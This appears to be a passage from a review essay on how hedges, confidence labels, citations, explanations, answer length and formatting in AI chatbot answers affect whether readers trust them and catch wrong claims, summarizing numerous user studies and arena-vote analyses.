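Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured how hedges affect people who can see the answer and check it. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw four right and four wrong answers from a fictional AI search engine, which used text from Microsoft's Copilot. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether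 the answer was right.

| Group and answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92% | 56% | 36 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89% | 48% | 41 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 95% | 67% | 28 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83% | 52% | 31 |

The impersonal hedge prevented only slightly more wrong answers than right ones. The first-person hedge did better, reducing wrong answers by 8 points and right ones by 3. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so small differences between them may be due to chance. Over all eight questions, people who saw the first-person hedge answered 73% correctly, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges. People without AI did about as well, at 74%, because the AI was wrong so often.

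A randomly placed hedge can help people tell correct answers from wrong ones if it leads them to check. People in the first-person group said they searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. A search is more likely to change someone's mind when the AI is wrong. But in Zhou's experiment with openings, people had only the wording to judge by, so a random hedge could not have helped them.

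In Kim's experiment, hedging some answers did not make people more likely to accept the unhedged wrong ones. People who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the wrong answers. People who saw some impersonal hedges also accepted 67% of the unhedged wrong answers, and people who saw some first-person hedges accepted 56%. A few first-person hedges may have made people more careful with every answer.

Half of the AI's answers were wrong, which makes hedging look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. For a system with 19 right answers to each wrong one, a randomly placed first-person hedge would be worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer did at least about seven times as much harm as failing to act on a right one (19 × 3.0/8.4). For the impersonal hedge, it would have to do about 15 times as much harm. Both thresholds would be lower for a system that hedged its wrong answers more often than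 its right ones.

Companies may still hesitate to use first-person hedges, even though they are better than impersonal ones, because people who saw them were less willing to use the system again. Those people rated their willingness at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for people who saw no hedges and 3.4 for people who saw impersonal ones.

### What readers think confidence means

The same wording can affect readers differently in different settings. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *Rel-A.I.* (2024), people relied less on answers with moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's" when the model usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They also relied on the model about 10% more for calculation questions. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 1.7% on average. A company therefore cannot assume that "probably" will have the same effect in a friendly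 tutor as in a terse search tool. But Steyvers and colleagues' work suggests that wording matched to a model's internal confidence can help readers judge its accuracy.

Percentages can be ambiguous too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI at least weekly. Some took 85% confidence as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One woman thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she would not need to. A high score would have discouraged her from verifying the answer even if the AI had not checked it.

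Warren's team then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw right or wrong answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with confidence labels, percentages or sources, and others with no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were skeptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

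The experiment is by far the largest of this group, but it measured opinions, so it does not show whether an indicator would have stopped anyone from acting on a wrong answer. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people mostly check answers by looking elsewhere or inspecting sources, and seldom by consulting the AI's confidence.

### Errors that a system makes with confidence

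Uncertainty marks may miss the errors where they are most needed. According to *SpanUQ*, estimates from repeated sampling show the least uncertainty when a model repeats the same false claim in every sample. The paper's own method looks for signs of uncertainty in the model's internal activity, but the paper warns that low uncertainty still does not guarantee a correct claim.

Evidence from older models supports this concern. When Zhou's team asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on a multiple-choice test, 47% of the confident answers were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged ones. The wording was somewhat informative, but not enough for readers to safely trust the confident answers.

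Confident errors also hurt people's performance on later questions. In another of Zhou's experiments, people saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. They scored only 86% on the remaining 30, even though the wording of those answers matched their accuracy perfectly. People who had instead seen five needlessly hedged right answers scored 98% on those questions. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that confident wrong answers do more lasting harm than needlessly hedged right ones.

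Gemini 4 Carbon seldom guessed on the AA-Omniscience benchmark when it lacked the answer, so it must have some usable signal of the gaps in its knowledge. A system could presumably use that signal to mark doubtful claims. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed far more often, so it either has a weaker signal or makes less use of it.

But Carbon still gave some wrong answers. The signal failed to stop it from giving them, so marks based on the same signal would probably miss many of them. Marks can still be worthwhile if they catch other errors and readers do not assume that unmarked text has been verified. Kim's results are reassuring about how readers treat unmarked text, but the greater agreement that Villavicencio's team found with the heat map is not.

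### Describing where a system fails

A company can warn people about a type of question without estimating the model's confidence in each claim. If tests show that a chatbot often gets children's doses wrong, the company could add a note to every answer about them. The note would cover errors of a known type even when the model makes them with full confidence. It is more specific than "AI can make mistakes" but less precise than a mark on the wrong number.

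In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested notes about how often an AI was wrong. The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, or identified satellite images or birds. Some had help from a simulated AI with planned errors. Each task had two difficult groups of items, such as very short reviews or two similar kinds of woodpecker. The AI was right on 40% or 20% of the items in these groups and on 95% of the others. Some participants saw the notes on items in the difficult groups.

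The notes clearly helped with the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people with no AI. The notes removed this disadvantage. They did not significantly improve accuracy in the other five difficult groups. Overall, people with the AI and the notes did better than unaided people on reviews and birds, but not significantly better than people with the AI alone. Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted descriptions promising but say the evidence is limited, which seems fair.

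A warning helps little if people cannot work out the right answer themselves. Most people can compare two woodpeckers once they know that the AI confuses them, but a fake review contains few clues that it is fake. The AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so participants could have been right on 80% of them by reversing its answer. Cabrera's team suggests that participants did not know whether to override the AI.

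The notes may also have made people rely more on the AI for items without a note. This was useful here because the AI was right on 95% of those items, but it would be dangerous if uncertainty were marked poorly. In practice, a company would have to find its system's weak spots before describing them, and test again whenever it changed the model.

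## Citations and explanations beside an answer

AI systems usually offer a link to a source, which lets readers check a claim they doubt. Suppose a chatbot gives 2,400 mg as the daily limit for ibuprofen without a prescription and links to the drug's official label. A reader who opens the link will find the true limit of 1,200 mg, but one who doesn't may trust the wrong dose more than if it had no link.

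A link makes a claim easier to check, but it also makes the claim look reliable to people who never check it. Few people open the links in Google's AI summaries, so for most readers the links only make the summaries look reliable. Citations can mislead professionals too. Blanchard and colleagues cite cases in which courts punished lawyers for filing AI-written documents with fabricated citations.

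An explanation, meaning the supporting detail a chatbot gives for its answer, can also make the answer more credible. Unlike a link, it adds further claims. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

### References and trust in identical text

The largest experiment on these signals, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), kept the wording of the answers the same. In spring 2024, 4,927 US adults saw Google's AI answers to nine searches. Five of the searches were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The others were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and climate change.

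Each participant saw all nine answers in one of six designs. One group saw plain AI answers, and another saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. The other four groups saw the AI answers with one addition each: clickable references, colored highlighting, a score for how many users had found them helpful, or a short introduction beforehand to how Google's AI search works.

Participants rated the accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness of each answer from 1 to 7, and the average of the five ratings was its trust score. They also rated how willing they were to share it with a friend. The table shows the difference from plain AI answers, in points:

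| Design | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Helpfulness score | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Introduction to AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

References raised trust by less than a tenth of a point, and the evidence for this is weaker than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treats one person's nine ratings as independent. In a stricter test, Li and Aral repeatedly reassigned participants to designs at random to see how often chance alone produced such a gap. The *p*-value for the effect on trust was then 0.03, instead of below 0.001. The helpfulness scores, which the researchers had made up, had a larger effect than references. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the score was low than when it was high.

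In some answers to seven of the searches, Li and Aral replaced one link with a bad one, which was broken for five searches and irrelevant for the other two. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that even invalid references create trust. But any other links in the same answer still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond if every link were invented. The margin of error is also wide enough that one bad link could cancel about half of the trust gained from references.

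When asked about government policies to fight inflation, Google's AI included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article on how governments fight deflation, so checking the source could have exposed the error. References still significantly raised trust in this answer.

People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page, but Li and Aral found no sign that these readers noticed the bad links. The researchers counted all clicks on the page, including those on the rating questions, so the data don't show how often people opened a source.

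The highlighting marked statements in green if they had a valid reference and in orange if Li and Aral had found conflicting evidence online. Some answers had both colors and others only orange. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the stated confidence is high or low, but they did not test green alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colors. If the two versions were about equally common, the averages imply that orange alone caused nearly all of the fall and that the two-color version left trust almost unchanged. Some of the lost trust may have been justified, since orange marked disputed claims.

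The experiment measured trust and willingness to share, so it can't show whether any design helped people detect wrong claims. Li and Aral reported errors in only two of the nine answers, and trusting a correct answer more does no harm.

### Random and irrelevant citations

In another experiment, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw irrelevant ones that the researchers had drawn at random from other people's questions.

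Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a number was enough to see the web address. When they checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have removed the unearned trust, but the people who checked may have been more doubtful from the start.

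In *Search Arena* (2025), users who voted on whole answers from AI search systems generally preferred those with more citations. Irrelevant citations counted almost as much in an answer's favor as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in the paper's statistical model. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that judges of answers to research questions preferred fewer, more varied citations. The judges also marked an answer down when the citations in its text did not match its reference list, a fault that readers can see without opening a link.

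If raters reward irrelevant citations, models trained on their ratings may learn to add more of them, just as this kind of training seems to have made models hedge less.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured people's decisions as well as their ratings of the AI's answers. In their experiment, 308 people answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

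Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
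| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers picked questions on which the wrong answer seemed more plausible. Sources improved it by 16 points. With sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so sources reduced harm regardless of how serious each kind of mistake was.

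Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. For a system that gives 19 right answers for each wrong one, an explanation with these effects would do more harm than good only if acting on a wrong answer were at least 45 times as damaging as discarding a right one (19 × 11.0/4.6). However, when people already had sources, adding an explanation undid most of the protection the sources gave against wrong answers.

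Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. People opened one for 25% of the wrong answers that came with sources and 27% of the right ones. They therefore had little sense of which answers needed checking, but checking seems to have helped. When Theta was wrong, 37% of those who opened a source answered correctly, compared with 24% of those who were given sources but did not open them and about 20% of those who were given none.

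People who clicked the links may have been more careful in general, so the links may have helped less than they appear to from these figures. Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is unclear whether people would reject a right answer because of a careless slip in its explanation.

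Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. A reader could then check the arithmetic in the Brazil answer without opening a source.

### Why the two findings on citations are compatible

Li and Aral found that references raise trust even when one of them is bad, while Kim and colleagues found that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers. The data from Kim and colleagues show both effects. When people saw sources beside a wrong answer without an explanation, they rated its justification at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 2.8 without sources. They also became more confident in their final choice, but they accepted the wrong answer less often. From the questionnaire alone, sources would have seemed to make wrong answers more convincing.

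One likely reason is that the sources reassured most people, while a minority found that the sources conflicted with the answer and changed their minds. After the experiment, one participant commented that they trusted the links more than Theta and went with the links when the two differed.

Average trust can also rise when people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If 95% of a system's answers were right, sources with the effects that Kim's team measured would raise overall acceptance by about five percentage points, even though acceptance of wrong answers would fall by ten points. Li and Aral's participants mostly saw answers without known errors, so a small rise in their average trust is compatible with that kind of improvement.

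The tasks also gave people different chances to catch a mistake. Each of Kim's questions had one correct answer, the links were real and relevant, and participants had to choose an answer. Many of Li and Aral's questions were about policy disputes that one web page could not settle, and participants only had to give ratings. In Ding's experiment, the random citations could not support the answers.

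Good links can therefore protect people who open them, but some people take the presence of a link as proof, and bad links mislead them. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that broken or worthless links could make an answer look more trustworthy.

### Full documents, passages and explanations

A reader given a link to a long document still has to find the relevant sentence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shorter aid works as well. They gave 162 people 15 AI-written answers to questions about three articles on endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and participants had to judge each one.

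A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The rest saw an explanation by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
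| Right answers accepted (estimated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimated) | 26% | 19% | 59% |
| Discrimination (estimated, points) | 65 | 65 | 39 |

The last three rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with explanations missed more than half of the errors. Their overall score still looks fairly good because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those.

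People shown passages could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as people shown the full article, and took 28% less time. Passages also made people more cautious, and they rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the passages did not contain enough evidence. This would be more likely for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. On such answers, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. They also seemed more accurate than those with passages, though that difference was not statistically significant.

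The experiment's design was unfavorable to explanations. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and judge whether it was correct. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided defense as an independent second opinion. A model prompted to look for mistakes might have helped them more. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give the case for and against a claim.

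They also excluded responses to articles where people had barely used the aid. The results therefore show how well each aid works for people who use it, but give little evidence of how many people would use it in ordinary life.

### What a checkable citation needs

The best-supported improvement is to show the exact source passage beside the claim. One false answer in Irons's experiment said that feeding predators had increased the breeding success of the capercaillie, a large grouse, by 35%. The article reported that the number of chicks per hen had risen by 130%. A reader who saw that sentence next to the answer could spot the error without searching the article.

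The source passage shown beside an answer should be a direct quotation, because a model's paraphrase could repeat the mistake in the answer. It should include enough surrounding text to show any caveat. Each passage should be attached to the claim it supports, since a list of links at the end leaves the reader to work out which source supports which claim.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures, notes that Anthropic's and Google's programming interfaces already return the cited text with the source's address. A developer could display that text next to the claim.

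Showing the cited passage without requiring a click would probably help readers check answers, because even small amounts of effort put people off. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. The sample was tiny, but ordinary users may well check even less, since these students had been asked to judge accuracy.

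Readers also need to see evidence against a claim. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that splits a cited sentence into separate claims and shows quotations that support or contradict each one. The reader can open a quotation in the original paper. If the quotation relies on another paper, the tool can show the relevant passage from that paper.

Fifteen graduate and medical students used this tool for one claim and a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers for another. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with this tool and 2.87 with the chatbot, and rated those written after using this tool as more faithful to the sources. One participant said that with the chatbot, they had to think of questions that might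 bring out opposing evidence.

These students were used to reading research papers and had ten minutes to examine a single claim. The experiment had no planted errors, so it shows improved understanding of mixed evidence but not improved detection of false claims.

No experiment in this section tested a passage that stayed visible beside each claim while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. Kim's and Irons's participants also saw far more errors than users of a good system would. If nearly every passage supports its claim, people may stop reading the passages, as they do with repeated warnings.

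A real passage can also seem to support a false claim. A chatbot might wrongly give 2,400 mg as the over-the-counter limit for ibuprofen and quote a true sentence about prescription doses beside it. Because the numbers would match, the reader would have to notice that the sentence did not apply to over-the-counter use.

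## Length, lists and bold type

Showing a source passage beside each claim makes an answer longer, and length itself affects how far readers trust an answer. Lists and bold type can also change which parts readers take in. Companies could adjust all three without knowing which claims are wrong, but there is less evidence about their effects than about those of citations.

### Longer answers and confidence

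In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers to exam or trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. In the main experiment on length, 179 of them saw answers of three lengths. The shortest answers had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The medium ones added a brief reason and typically ran to 24 to 34 words. The longest gave a full explanation in roughly 65 to 115 words, depending on the model.

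Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with a brief reason than in answers alone, and most confident in those with a full explanation. But the explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone who guesses. It was 57% with answers alone and 54% with full explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78% on the same measure.

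The full explanations also contained more reasoning, so length was not the only difference. An expert might have used that reasoning to find a mistake, but most participants knew too little about the subjects. The researchers suggest that participants took length as a sign of accuracy.

The wording of the answers also had a strong effect. The researchers had the models sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of their internal confidence. To simulate a system whose wording matches its confidence, they then kept only the ratings of answers where the wording happened to match. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. People also told right answers from wrong ones better than a separate group that had seen the models' ordinary explanations.

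Participants could tell from the matched wording which answers to doubt, but this did not help them answer the questions, because they had no better answers of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who could look up the answer would benefit more from matched wording.

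### Errors caught at three lengths

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the length of an answer affects how many errors people catch. They showed 24 professionals 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test, such as whether an argument depends on a certain assumption. Seven of the answers contained a planted error. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into short, medium and long. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

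| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Right answers accepted | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |
| Discrimination (points) | −4 | 35 | 10 |

Of 100 wrong answers, readers would accept about 75 if the answers were short, 46 if they were medium and 69 if they were long. Readers would accept 23 fewer wrong answers at medium length than at long, without rejecting more right ones. If length caused this difference, its effect would be larger than the benefit Kim and colleagues found from adding sources.

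There are good reasons to doubt that readers catch more errors in medium answers than in long ones. The intervals are wide enough that the two rates could be equal. Each question had an answer of only one length, and the seven wrong answers were spread over three length groups, so each group had only two or three on average. One or two obvious errors among the medium answers could therefore have produced most of the difference. The statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others but not for some participants being more careful than others, so the intervals may be too narrow.

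Friedman and colleagues also used an unusual kind of error. They changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. A careful reader could therefore notice the mismatch, whereas a wrong drug dose usually comes with no such clue. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

Friedman and colleagues recommend limiting the length of answers unless the user asks for more detail. Their evidence is too weak to justify a rule, and it does not support making answers as short as possible, since participants missed about three-quarters of the errors in short answers. Cutting text can also remove caveats, and the research reports in Singha Roy's study became longer as they became more faithful.

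### One answer as prose and as a list

Lists and bold type may matter more for caveats than for false claims. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot how to lower blood pressure without drugs. It could answer in a paragraph:

> Replace table salt with a salt substitute, unless you have kidney disease, because most substitutes contain potassium, which can build up to dangerous levels. Walk briskly for 30 minutes a day. Cut down on alcohol, but if you drink heavily every day, see a doctor first, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

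It could also lay out the same advice as a list:

> - **Replace table salt with a salt substitute**
> - **Walk briskly for 30 minutes a day**
> - **Cut down on alcohol**
>
> If you have kidney disease, do not use a salt substitute, because most contain potassium, which can build up to dangerous levels. If you drink heavily every day, see a doctor before cutting down, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

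The list is easier to scan and remember, but it separates two pieces of advice from their exceptions. A woman with kidney disease who reads the paragraph sees the exception in the same sentence as the advice, but in the list she can read a complete instruction and stop before she reaches the exception. She might also copy the three bold lines into a note for her husband, who would then buy the salt substitute.

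The bold type adds to the problem because it emphasizes the advice and leaves the exceptions plain, so readers may skim them.

Lists can avoid both problems. The first item could read "**Replace table salt with a salt substitute, unless you have kidney disease**", which keeps the advice and its exception together for anyone who skims or copies the list. Research on warning labels also suggests that lists are better for some purposes, such as finding a symptom quickly.

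A list can also make claims look equally well supported. In a paragraph, a writer can say that one remedy works in most people and that another "may help a little". When a model shortens these claims into parallel list items, it often drops the qualifications, and removing the bullets afterward would not restore them.

### Experiments on layout

These effects are plausible but mostly untested. No published experiment seems to have changed only the bullets or bold type in a set of chatbot answers and counted how many errors readers accepted.

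The closest study is *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* by Lim, Shin and Hong (2026). They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge and present its reasoning in six formats, then planted errors in some of the solutions. Each of the 50 participants checked one problem in all six formats, in random order, and picked out the step with the error if they saw one.

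| Format | Preferred overall | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Smaller problems solved in turn | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| One of several attempts, with a score for how well they agreed | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

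Plain steps did best on both measures of accuracy. With the most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, people missed more than 40% of the errors and saw errors in nearly a fifth of the correct solutions. A company that chose the format users liked most would therefore have left them judging solutions less accurately than they did with plain steps.

Participants' opinions still had some value. The smaller-problems format got the most votes as the best for locating errors, and it came second on that measure. Its weakness was false alarms, which people are less likely to notice in themselves.

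Each percentage comes from only about two dozen judgments, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two and five mistakes. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the formats differed in length and wording as well as layout. For the general-knowledge problems, the researchers could plant errors in only two of the six formats, which makes the comparison slightly uneven.

The risk of emphasis is clearer in an experiment on highlighting. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers were right. Some of them saw reasoning in which the facts taken from the question were highlighted. These students worked about 25% faster, at 47 seconds per answer compared with 62, and recognized 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% without highlights. But they caught only 55% of the wrong answers, a smaller share than students who saw no highlights. The highlights seem to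 have made both right and wrong answers more believable.

Faster checking could be worth that drawback where errors are rare and do little harm, but not for drug doses. Bold type doesn't point to evidence as these highlights did, but it could have a similar effect if readers assume someone has picked out the important facts.

### How models learn to format

Part of the habit probably comes from the text used to train models. Programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, and forums such as Reddit, use markdown, which marks formatting with ordinary characters. Two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet point. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, argues that models pick up this style because much of the best-organized text online is in markdown, though there are no public figures on markdown's share of the training data.

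Freeburg compared two versions of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics. The base version, trained only to continue text, used 28 headings, bullets and other markdown features. The version Meta trained further to follow instructions used five. So a model can have the habit of using markdown before a company trains it to please users, and that training can weaken the habit.

The later training also gives each company's models their own style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, replaced the text of models' answers with "xxx" and kept only the formatting. A classifier then correctly identified 73% of the time which of five chatbots from 2024 had written an answer, compared with 20% for guessing. For four base models, its accuracy was only 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

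Newer models still format their answers differently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 18 models to the same open-ended questions. Each model was much more consistent with itself than with other models in whether it used headers and bold or italic type. The models were more alike in whether they used lists, and that similarity grew from 2024 to 2026 among the model families the study followed. A user who switches chatbots may therefore see the same caveat in bold in one and in plain text in another.

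Qiu and colleagues also followed two open models through their later training. Distinctive formatting appeared when developers trained the models to imitate example answers. Training on preferences then made the two models differ more in their use of headers but less in how heavily they used lists.

In preference training, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people or other models will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. If the raters favor bold type, the chatbot can learn to use more of it even where it adds nothing. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that both human raters and GPT-4 favored longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an agreeable tone. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, but the human raters did not.

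These preferences can lead people to trust less accurate answers. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants chose which of two answers they trusted more. Many picked the answer that was objectively lower in quality when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

Developers can correct a reward model's preference for formatted answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a test with about 71,600 pairs of answers. The researchers added pairs in which a bold answer (0.7% of the training pairs) or a bulleted answer (1.4%) counted as better than a plain one. Filtering out biased pairs only partly removed the resulting bias and made the reward model worse at other comparisons. The paper's own method brought the preference for formatted answers close to 50%, where 50% means no preference.

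### Votes in the French arena

Public comparison sites, known as arenas, give companies another reason to format heavily. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which companies can use to promote their models.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. For each feature, they estimated how much an answer's odds of winning rose when it exceeded its rival on that feature by one standard deviation of the differences between paired answers.

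| Feature | Considered alone | Allowing for other formatting | Also allowing for length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

The figures shrink from left to right because long answers usually have more lists and bold type, so the votes cannot fully separate the effects of these features. In the last column, the association for lists is too small to distinguish from chance. An 11% rise in the odds is also modest, since it would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 53%.

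The association with bold type was stronger for some subjects where mistakes can do serious harm. It was 36% for health and 44% for law, compared with 22% across all subjects under the same method, although the estimates for single subjects are less certain. It was much stronger when people voted after one question (30%) than after a longer conversation (7%). Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work, but people who chose to continue talking may have differed in other ways.

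Arenas can adjust their rankings for these differences, which they call style control. The usual method gives each model a strength and each feature a weight, then finds the values that best fit the votes:

> log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (weight of bold × extra bold in A) + (weight of lists × extra lists in A) + …

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A uses more bold by one standard deviation. With a weight of 0.174, which corresponds to the 19% in the table, A would win about 54% of the votes. Without style control, those extra wins would raise A's score by about 30 points on Compar:IA's scale, as if A were the better model.

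Adjusting for style can change a ranking greatly. On Compar:IA's website in July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th without style control and first with it, while Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th. But the adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with seven tests of ability, adjusting for formatting did not improve the agreement.

One reason could be that better models also organize their answers better, in which case style control removes part of what makes those answers good. Another possible reason is that formatting sways voters regardless of content. The researchers say that telling these explanations apart would take an experiment that randomly changes the formatting and keeps the content fixed.

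The votes also don't show whether the winning answers were correct, or whether the bold type was on claims or caveats. If voters reward bold type wherever it appears, a company could win just as many votes by bolding caveats. But if they mainly like direct answers in bold, AI companies have little incentive to stress caveats, just as drug advertisers have little incentive to stress risks.

### Developers' guidelines on formatting and caveats

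Some developers have told their models to format less. In November 2025, Anthropic published instructions telling Claude Opus 4.5 to avoid heavy use of bold type, headers and lists, and to format only as much as clarity requires. OpenAI appears to have moved in the same direction. In Freeburg's test, GPT-4.1 used about six markdown features per 1,000 words of an essay, and the newer GPT-5.4 used none.

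The guidelines also discourage unnecessary caveats. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI listed excessive hedging and disclaimers as wasted text. But it asked models to express uncertainty where this should affect what the user does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

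This advice is sensible, but it mainly concerns how much formatting and hedging to use, not where to put a necessary caveat. A model could follow it and still give the advice about salt substitutes in its first sentence and the exception for kidney disease in its last.

Users can change the formatting by asking. When Freeburg asked twelve models for plain paragraphs, eleven stopped using markdown and the twelfth used very little. For the blood-pressure question, it might be more useful to ask the model to state each exception in the same sentence as the advice it limits.

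## Testing and regulating how AI answers are presented

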